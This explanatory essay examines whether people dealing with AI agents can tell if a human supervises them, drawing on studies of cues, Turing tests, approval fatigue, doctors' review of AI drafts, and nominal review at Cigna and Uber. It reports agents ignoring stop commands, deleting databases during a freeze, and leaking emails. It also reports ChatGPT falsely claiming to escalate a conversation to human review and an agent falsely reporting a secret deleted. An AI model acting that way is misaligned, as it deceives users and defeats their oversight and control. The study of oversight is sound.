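# When people wrongly assume that a human is supervising an AI agent

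## What does it mean for an AI agent to be supervised, and who has to guess?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, buying goods, editing files or making phone calls, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works toward goals a user has specified and reasons "with some degree of autonomy". The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A principal who has handed over a task can check every step, check occasionally, or leave the agent unattended. People who deal with the agent often assume that a human is supervising it, and they usually have no way to find out whether this is true.

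Those people are third parties, meaning anyone affected by an agent's actions other than its principal or developer. A counterparty negotiates, contracts or trades with the agent, like a man selling a used bicycle who haggles by text with a buyer's agent. A recipient gets a message from it, like a school secretary who opens an emailed request to move a parents' evening appointment. A bystander is near the system or feels its effects without dealing with it, like a pedestrian stepping around a stalled delivery robot. Bystanders can also be far from the system. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed another member from a waitlist. The agent could not restore that person's place, and the person had no connection to the agent or its user.

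The human who supervises an agent need not be its principal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the principal, who grants authority, from an operator, who may approve or monitor on the principal's behalf, and from the affected people, who do neither. Developers make similar distinctions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, recognises "non-principal humans", such as the other speaker when Claude translates for someone. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. The customer of an airline's booking agent is harder to classify. Anthropic would class her as a user, and it counts users as principals because Claude should give weight to their instructions. But the airline chose and configured the agent,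 and she can see no more of its supervision than a stranger could, so "counterparty" describes her better.

### What a third party could assume under each form of supervision

Supervision is a human's ability and readiness to notice what an agent does and to stop or correct it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions an overseer must meet: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what is happening), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A night clerk with a stop button but no screen lacks epistemic access. A clerk with both may still be too drunk to use them, or may not care. All of these clerks count as "a human in the loop". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned about automated decisions in general that adding a human is by itself unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

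Under the closest supervision, a human approves each action, such as an email, a bid or a refund, before the agent takes it. A third party could then assume that somebody had a chance to catch an error before it arrived, which no looser arrangement guarantees. It is less certain that they took the chance. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step, and that a person who sees every step may miss the one that mattered among hundreds. Review is nominal when a human signs off on something without examining it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the rule that a decision remains fully automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it.

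An agent with a human "approver" may also not need approval for everything it does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks five roles a user can take, from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who can only watch or switch the agent off. In the fourth role, approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs consent, and the agent does everything else without asking.

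Under live monitoring, a human watches the agent work and can halt it. The third party could assume that a run of errors will end early, though the first error may already have done harm. But the human may not be able to stop the agent in time. In one of the 695 incidents Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent start deleting her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It ignored her commands, and she had no working way to stop it until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Both agents were harming their own users, who were in the best position to see what was happening.

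When a human reviews an agent's work afterwards, an error reaches the third party first. The third party could assume that someone may notice later and fix whatever can still be fixed. A company can reissue a wrong invoice, but the waitlist place was gone. Zhu and Cai describe consulting a human only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control". Reviewers also take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found that they did so, for example by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the findings may not apply widely. Still, these were frequent users reviewing work in their own field, and a shop owner skimming last night's messages seems unlikely to read more closely.

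Some agents have a named person who is responsible for the result but does not watch the agent work. For example, a landlord's name may appear under every automatic reply, and complaints go to him. Strictly speaking, this is not supervision, because he learns of a problem only when someone tells him. The arrangement usefully gives the third party someone to contact and perhaps to claim against, but no reason to assume that anyone will catch an error. No human may check what the agent did until the third party complains.

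Sometimes nobody is supervising the agent, because the principal started it and left, or set it to run nightly and forgot about it. A third party then cannot assume that anyone will catch the agent's errors, and may be the first human to read what it wrote.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers doing four kinds of oversight work, and two of them, configuring the agent and planning the task with it, happen before the agent has done anything. Limits set in advance vary in strength. A spending cap that the payment software enforces protects a seller even when nobody is monitoring the agent. A rule typed into the agent's instructions is much weaker. Wang and colleagues describe it as a request that the agent weighs against others, and they cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database during an explicit freeze on changes. A third party who knows about either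 kind of limit knows what the agent is supposed to avoid, but still can't tell whether anyone will look at the message they have just received.

Supervision can also differ from one action to the next. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that a system may have a checkpoint for deleting files and none for sending messages. Supervision status, meaning which kind of supervision applies, if any, therefore describes a single action, and one agent may have several statuses.

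### Human or AI, watched or unwatched

"Is this a human or an AI?" and "Is a human watching?" are separate questions. They sound like the same question because whoever wrote an ordinary letter has also seen it. Mass mailings weakened that link long ago, and AI agents break it, so all four combinations below are ordinary.

| | A human checks before it takes effect | No human is watching |
|---|---|---|
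| Openly labelled as AI | A clinic's booking assistant introduces itself as an AI, and a receptionist confirms each appointment before the patient hears back. | A shop's chat window carries the label "AI assistant" and settles refund claims all night while the staff sleep. |
| Not labelled as AI | A property manager has an AI draft a reply to a tenant, corrects the date, and sends it under her own name. | A sales agent sends 400 emails overnight signed "Dan", and nobody at the company reads them. |

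An AI disclosure, a statement that the sender or speaker is an AI, places a message in the top row but doesn't show which column it belongs in, because it doesn't reveal whether a human is supervising the agent. The clinic's patient and the shop's customer could read identical labels and still be in different positions if the agent made a mistake. The tenant might feel cheated to learn that an AI drafted her letter, yet she is better protected against a wrong date than the customer is against a wrong refund.

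It can be hard to tell even whether the other party is a person or an AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that organisations cannot enforce disclosure. A business can offer separate interfaces for people and their agents, but an undeclared agent may still use the human one, and capable agents increasingly defeat the CAPTCHA-style puzzles meant to keep software out. Businesses may also build and test their own agents on the assumption that they will deal with a human, which becomes less safe as customers and suppliers start sending agents.

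### Guessing from cues

Someone who cannot see the column has to infer it. A supervision cue is anything a third party takes as a sign that a human is supervising. It is a false cue if the supervision it suggests is absent, even if no one meant to mislead.

Wang and colleagues give an example from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Its AI support agent answered customers as "Sam" and blamed a login bug on a single-device policy that did not exist. The human name and official support channel suggested a person who knew the rules, so customers took the reply as an official statement from a company representative. Customers complained publicly, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

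Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by scraping their websites without their knowledge, and some listings showed prices and stock that did not match the retailer's own site. Shoppers saw a normal listing, which implies that a seller wrote it and stands behind it. Someone at Amazon may have checked the listings, but the retailer, whose check a shopper would count on, had not. Wang and colleagues classify this as "unclear provenance", a category that covers 224 of their 695 incidents. That figure is not a count of false cues, because the category also includes fabricated sources and missing attributions, and incident databases contain only reported incidents.

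False cues matter because they harm trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Suppose an agent gets 5 messages in 100 wrong, and a human who reads each one catches four out of five errors, so one bad message in 100 gets through. If a recipient assumes that a human is checking the messages when nobody is, she underestimates the risk by a factor of five. She can make this mistake even if she judges the AI's own reliability correctly. A recipient who wrongly assumes that nobody is checking may spend an hour verifying a message that a careful human has already checked.

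### Why the principal can see and the third party cannot

A principal can know whether an agent is supervised because the principal, or someone working for the principal, decided how it would run. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, so a strong or weak agent can be set to ask before every action or to run alone. Someone who knows which company's model wrote an email therefore knows little about whether anyone read it before it was sent. The principal's side has the settings, the approval prompts and the activity log, and can know whether anyone opened the log. Principals can overrate their own attention, but they can at least check. A third party gets the finished message, which may be identical word for word whether or not a human approved it, and if they ask the agent, the reply comes from the same source as the message.

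Published documentation could in principle narrow the gap. Shi and DiFranzo examined how much a member of the public can work out from it about how an agent is controlled. They reviewed 63 public documents about systems that act beyond generating text. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document clearly showed functions such as checkpoints and contestability. A checkpoint had to be a pause, check or request before a consequential action. They rated a general statement about having a human in the loop as only "partly visible" unless the timing and type of action were clear. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy.

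| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
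| Route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Nearly half the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect other people, but only one clearly described how an affected person could object. It was a general framework for designing contestable AI and did not describe a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator can have a complete technical record of an action while the person it affected was never told that an agent was involved, has no reference number to quote and has no way to get a correction.

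The counts measure only what is publicly visible. Shi and DiFranzo note that the systems may have unpublished controls, so the table cannot show how many agents lack a checkpoint. They chose documents for their technical detail rather than at random, and one person did the main coding, with no second coder to test agreement. Researchers also have little reason to describe a complaints process in a paper. Still, the 17 documents that were not research papers show the same pattern: 11 clearly showed the tools and 9 the traces, but only 1 showed a checkpoint and 1 a route to challenge. Hidden controls would matter a great deal to an estimate of how safe these systems are, but they matter less to the school secretary reading the email. A checkpoint she cannot see may stop an error, but it cannot help her decide how far to rely on the message.

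## What makes people infer that a human is watching?

The school secretary can judge the email only by what reaches her, such as a familiar address, a signature or an apology for the slow reply. A cue like this is evidence that a human checked the message only if it appears more often in checked messages than in unchecked ones. Suppose a human checks half the messages she receives, and a personal signature appears on 90% of the checked messages and 10% of the unchecked ones. Then a human has checked nine out of ten signed messages. If software starts putting the same signature on 90% of the unchecked messages, the figure falls to one in two, the same as for all the messages she receives. The signed messages look the same as before, so she may go on trusting them as much as she used to.

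### What each cue used to show

A text from a friend's number used to mean that a person, usually the friend, had typed it. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. Sataua (2026) points out that the person installing it has to approve the access, while the other people in the conversations do not. By default the user must also approve a message before it is sent, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to keep this per-message approval enabled, which implies that users can switch it off. The recipient sees the same number whether or not a person approved the message.

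A signature on a letter suggested that a person had looked at it, because most people glanced at a letter when they signed it. Email programs weakened this cue by adding a stored signature to every message, though a person still pressed "send". An AI agent can add the signature and send the email itself, as the sales agent did when it signed 400 overnight emails "Dan".

A company's name at the end of a message used to suggest that an employee had written it, or had at least approved the template. The name still identifies who should be held responsible for the message, but an unattended agent can add it too. Some customers no longer trust it as a sign of human involvement. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI`s Human Review Does Not Pass the Turing Test*, a user complains that they asked for help with a bug and got basic troubleshooting steps instead of anything they could recognise as human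 review.

The word "I" used to imply a human writer, but language models also use it because they learned from text that people wrote. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that readers took first-person wording as a sign of a human author, although it was no more typical of the human-written texts in the study than of the AI-written ones. A sentence like "I've looked into this for you" may mislead readers into thinking that a person wrote the message and checked the matter.

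Personal details used to narrow down who could be writing. If a message mentioned last summer's trip, the writer had probably been there or knew someone who had. An agent with access to an inbox can look the trip up. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) describes a system built to imitate the paper's lead author in text chats with friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years. The system had 434,085 messages from about a decade of his conversations, a personality test and an autobiography, and it retrieved relevant old messages before each reply. When the system and another friend both pretended to be him, the friend judging the game picked the system as the real person in 7 of 10 games. When the system competed with the lead author, his friends picked him in 13 of 20. With so few games, both results are compatible with guessing. Asked afterwards whether any player might have been an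 AI, 14 of the 20 friends reported no suspicion.

Personal details still helped one friend, who recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The system had access to the same exchange but did not respond to it. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, and newer models may make better use of what they retrieve.

An apology suggests that somebody noticed a mistake and will try not to repeat it, but an AI agent can apologise without becoming more careful. In February 2026, in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher, who did not own an agent called Ash, accused it of violating his privacy. Ash apologised, but when he kept pressing, it sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing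 to do with him, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones.

People need time to read and type, so a pause or a typing indicator used to suggest that someone was at a keyboard, but chatbot designers now add delays on purpose. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which Gnewuch and colleagues based each delay on the complexity of the reply and of the message before it. People found the chatbot more human and the conversation more satisfying than when it answered at once. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) had participants try three chatbots that generated answers with the same model. One typed quickly, one paused as if hesitating, and one paused and also visibly deleted and rewrote words. Participants preferred the third and found it more natural and trustworthy, while some called the one that only paused "dumb" and "robotic". The experiment was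 preliminary, but the result is a problem for trust calibration because the extra trust came from how the text appeared, not from a better model.

These studies provide only limited evidence about deception. Zhou and Hu note that participants in the earlier delay studies knew they were talking to a machine, so a delay made a known chatbot seem more human without convincing anyone that a human was there. Wellyanto and colleagues tested deception more directly, since their participants did not know that an AI was playing. Their system took about 25 seconds to reply, compared with a median of 26 for the humans, and none of the six friends who suspected an AI mentioned timing.

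### How well people can tell who wrote something

Research on spotting AI text is older and larger than research on any single cue. In six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and holiday-rental sites, some from real profiles and others written by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

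Participants still agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, which suggests that they shared rules of thumb. Several of these rules were wrong. For example, participants tended to take grammatical errors as a sign of AI, but the AI texts contained fewer errors than the human ones. The researchers then used participants' judgments to select AI texts that fitted the rules. New readers rated these texts as human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for texts written by humans. The models predate ChatGPT, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but the method would presumably work at least as well with better models.

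People have more evidence to judge from in a conversation, because they can ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people for a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. Each judge exchanged messages with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but in only 36% when it was told only to convince the judge that it was human. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they were not just guessing.

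*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version of the study, adds an experiment with 205 new participants and games of fifteen minutes instead of five. Judges picked GPT-5, playing the same character, as the human in 59% of its games. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned writing style and the flow of the conversation. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when judges typed something bizarre or ordered the other party to ignore its instructions than when they asked about the weather or human experiences, but few people would try either of the more accurate approaches with a letting agent.

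Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to be better at telling a human from an AI because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games against GPT-5.2, 17 judges identified the human, 16 picked the AI and 3 were too unsure to count. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), who read news instead of having a conversation, also could not reliably distinguish AI-written from human-written text.

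People can sometimes tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were correct about 73% of the time, so they could still hear some difference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Bergen's finding that frequent chatbot users did no better than others. Perhaps a model is easier to recognise from a long article in its default style than from a few short messages in which it was told to use slang. If so, a regular user of these tools might recognise an unedited AI-written sales email but fail to recognise an agent set up to sound like a particular colleague.

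### Why authorship is only indirect evidence

All of these experiments asked people who was human or who wrote a text, but none asked whether they thought anyone had checked the text or could stop the system that produced it. People can be wrong about the author and still right to think that someone is supervising. In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, a friend who mistook the system for the author was wrong about who was writing, but a human facilitator watched every session with the AI and could halt it.

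A person can know that they are dealing with an AI and still assume that someone is supervising it. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says people understand that AI makes mistakes but hope that there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". This is one expert's impression, not a survey result. If he is right, many people would still be wrong about supervision even if they could always recognize AI text.

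The accuracy figures also don't carry over directly to ordinary messages. Judges in a Turing test know that one of the two parties is a machine and are trying to identify it. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that people in everyday conversation tend to believe that others are who they claim to be, which would make an AI harder to notice. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 needed detailed instructions to play a convincing human, and a clinic has no reason to give its booking agent such a persona. The experiments are good evidence that style is a poor guide to whether a human wrote a message, but they can't show how many people assume that a human is supervising.

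People also make the reverse error of assuming that no human is involved. *Agents of Chaos* describes an owner who saw two agents replying to each other, apparently in an endless loop, panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a human had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The owner made this mistake despite having far more access to the agents than any recipient of their emails would have. One of the agents introduced itself by email as an "Autonomous AI Agent", although humans initiated most of what the agents did during the study.

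### Explicit false statements

Readers may infer from a signature that a human is involved, but an AI can also state outright that a human is reviewing the conversation. Someone who has learned to ignore signatures and typing indicators may still believe the AI when it says this in answer to a direct question.

In 2025, over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. When he realised that the chatbot had been reinforcing his delusions, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" so that the company could review it. Brooks was sceptical, and wrote "Prove to me you're self reporting" in a passage that Futurism quotes. ChatGPT kept insisting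 that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

None of this was true. Adler studied the full transcript with Brooks's permission and published his analysis in October 2025. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and did not think ChatGPT could report a conversation, but he told Nolan that its claims were convincing enough to make him doubt himself. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks had no comparable way to check. Although he was ChatGPT's user, he could see no more of what OpenAI's staff were doing than a third party could.

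Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support team himself, repeatedly and in detail, so humans at the company did hear from him. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or missed the point, and some offered advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI also had software that could detect when ChatGPT was validating a user excessively, but Adler found that nothing in the company's safety process acted on the signal. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. Tech Justice Law reports that Brooks has sued the company.

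Smaller versions of this probably happen often, though the evidence is anecdotal. A commenter on a post at downes.ca describes trying to report a bug to the newsletter company Substack and reaching only a chatbot. The chatbot agreed to have a person email the commenter. The commenter had not given an email address, so the chatbot made one up, and no email had arrived several weeks later.

Agents that can act also make false statements about what they have done. A researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup, then reported that the secret was gone. Natalie had only Ash's report to go on, but its owner, Chris, could open the mailbox on the email provider's website, where he found the message still there. Shapira and colleagues also list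 misrepresentations of human intent, authority and ownership among the agents' repeated failures, so an agent's claim that its owner has approved something deserves the same caution. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and did not measure how often agents make such claims, and they had ignored the agent software's security recommendations.

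## How often is a human watching, and how closely?

A recipient who can't tell from a signature or an apology whether a human is supervising an agent can still estimate how likely that is from how often humans supervise agents in general. If humans checked nine in ten agent-written emails, the school secretary could rely on the next one more than if they checked one in ten.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents built on Claude. The calls came from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude classified each call from its context because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard,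 such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, in 80%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

The true share of supervised calls is probably below 73%. That figure counts calls with a human "in the loop in some way", which is a looser standard than supervision. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human who was not there. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering anything, for example when a company has Claude screen users' comments for abuse. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound, though it could be too low in places because a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

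Humans appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the pattern holds outside coding, a human is less likely to check each message when an agent negotiates a lease over twenty messages than when it confirms a single appointment, even though more can go wrong in the negotiation.

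### From tool calls to messages

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is the kind of action a third party is likely to encounter. The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. The 73% is an average over all the calls, so it doesn't show how many of those 8,000 a human saw. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Counting tool calls also gives coding more weight, because an agent might make 200 calls to edit 200 files but only one to send an email.

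The study does give some hints about agents that deal with outsiders. Claude scored groups of similar actions for autonomy from 1 to 10, where a low score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Restaurant reservations scored between 3 and 4. Sorting customer service requests scored above 6, and sending meeting reminders to participants averaged 7.6, among the highest scores Anthropic lists, though the reminders scored only 1.7 for risk. These scores are rough judgments, more useful for comparing actions than as measurements. Still, someone who gets an automatic meeting reminder has little reason to think the organiser saw it first.

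Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, and see how people's habits changed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for code, which a developer can test and correct before releasing it, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. Monitoring would help much less with email, because interrupting the agent cannot recall a message it has already sent.

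These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and human approval has since become less common in Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. On 14 August the company began replacing the prompts in new sessions on several plans with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Users now learn of a blocked action mainly when the agent can't find another way forward, for instance after three blocks in a row.

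An automated check may protect a third party better than an inattentive human would, but it is built to catch particular dangers. Anthropic designed this one to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It might well stop an agent from sending a customer file to a stranger, but it seems much less likely to stop an email the user asked for that gives the wrong date.

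### Approving without looking

Even when a product asks for a person's approval, that person may not be paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August 2026 the company put the approval rate at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests. Still, one reason to suspect carelessness is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. People evidently do push back when the agent shows them something they want to read.

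Anthropic also tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

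Anthropic published these results to justify removing the prompts, so it had a stake in how human reviewers performed. The testers also worked in a purpose-built environment where mistakes could not damage their own systems, and real users would presumably take more care. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and had earlier said the automated check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

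Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give several reasons why careful review is rare. The person overseeing an agent is usually also using it to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. They also revive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the situation when something goes wrong. For example, a property manager who wrote every letter to her tenants would remember that the boiler in flat 6 was replaced in March, but after a year of approving an agent's drafts, she may not notice when one promises to replace it again.

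### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Messages to patients resemble the secretary's situation more than coding commands do, because a professional reads a draft that an outsider will rely on. In a 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edit them as needed. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

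Each of the four errors in the AI's drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors reviewing them, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

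Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the message and left the error in. A patient could therefore correctly believe that her doctor had personally reworded a reply and still receive dangerous advice. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages to patients, but waives it if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who read the draft and missed the error would seem to meet that condition.

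The simulation involved only 20 doctors from one region and no real patients, so it can't give a precise error rate for ordinary practice. Doctors also seem more selective about AI drafts at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similarly low use in other real-world pilots, where clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. So fewer unexamined drafts probably reach patients than the simulation suggests, though it also shows that doctors can edit a draft without catching its error.

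People use AI drafts mainly to save time, but reviewing them carefully takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a large rural health system, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the AI replies than writing replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A busy doctor can then stop using the drafts or check them less thoroughly, and a patient can't tell which the doctor has done.

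Better drafts may not lead to better review. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and complacency tends to grow as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI gets 10 messages in 100 wrong and its reviewer catches half of them, so 5 bad messages get through. A better AI gets 2 in 100 wrong, but its less vigilant reviewer catches only one in five, so 1.6 get through on average. Recipients are safer with the second system, but almost entirely because of the AI, and having "a human review every message" protects them less than before.

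### A human name on an automatic decision

Nominal review can be harder for a recipient to detect than no review at all, because the organisation can put a real person's name on the letter. US courts have heard cases about debt-collection letters sent under the names of lawyers who had not read them. Health insurance provides a large-scale example.

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying in a letter signed by Cheryl Dopke, a doctor and Cigna medical director, that the test was not "medically necessary". In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna produced such letters with the help of software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared the test on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that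 doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, including 121,000 denied by one doctor, Dopke. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or roughly 100 hours in total.

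Van Terheyden had medical training, which most patients lack, and he suspected from the vague wording that nobody had looked at his case. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. A doctor's signature may have helped keep that number low, since patients have less reason to contest a decision if they believe a doctor has weighed their case.

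Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a public reply, Cigna said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, the system pays 94% of the claims automatically, and most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. It also said the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. The 94% refers to approvals, which need no doctor, so it does not conflict with the reported 1.2 seconds per denial. Cigna's reply did not include a different figure for review time.

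Patients have since brought a class action. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. Courthouse News reported that the judge cited Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The two sides were still exchanging evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, so the court has yet to decide whether the doctors' reviews were genuine.

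Judges in the Netherlands ruled on a similar dispute after Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber's privacy notice had said it might deactivate users automatically, but when the drivers sued, Uber argued that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told the court that software flagged possible fraud and two members of a risk team made the final decision, under internal rules requiring them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

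In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this account for three of the drivers, overturning the lower court. The court found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023), so the decisions counted as fully automated. Uber had not explained what its employees contributed, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation, which made human intervention plausible, so that driver lost on this point.

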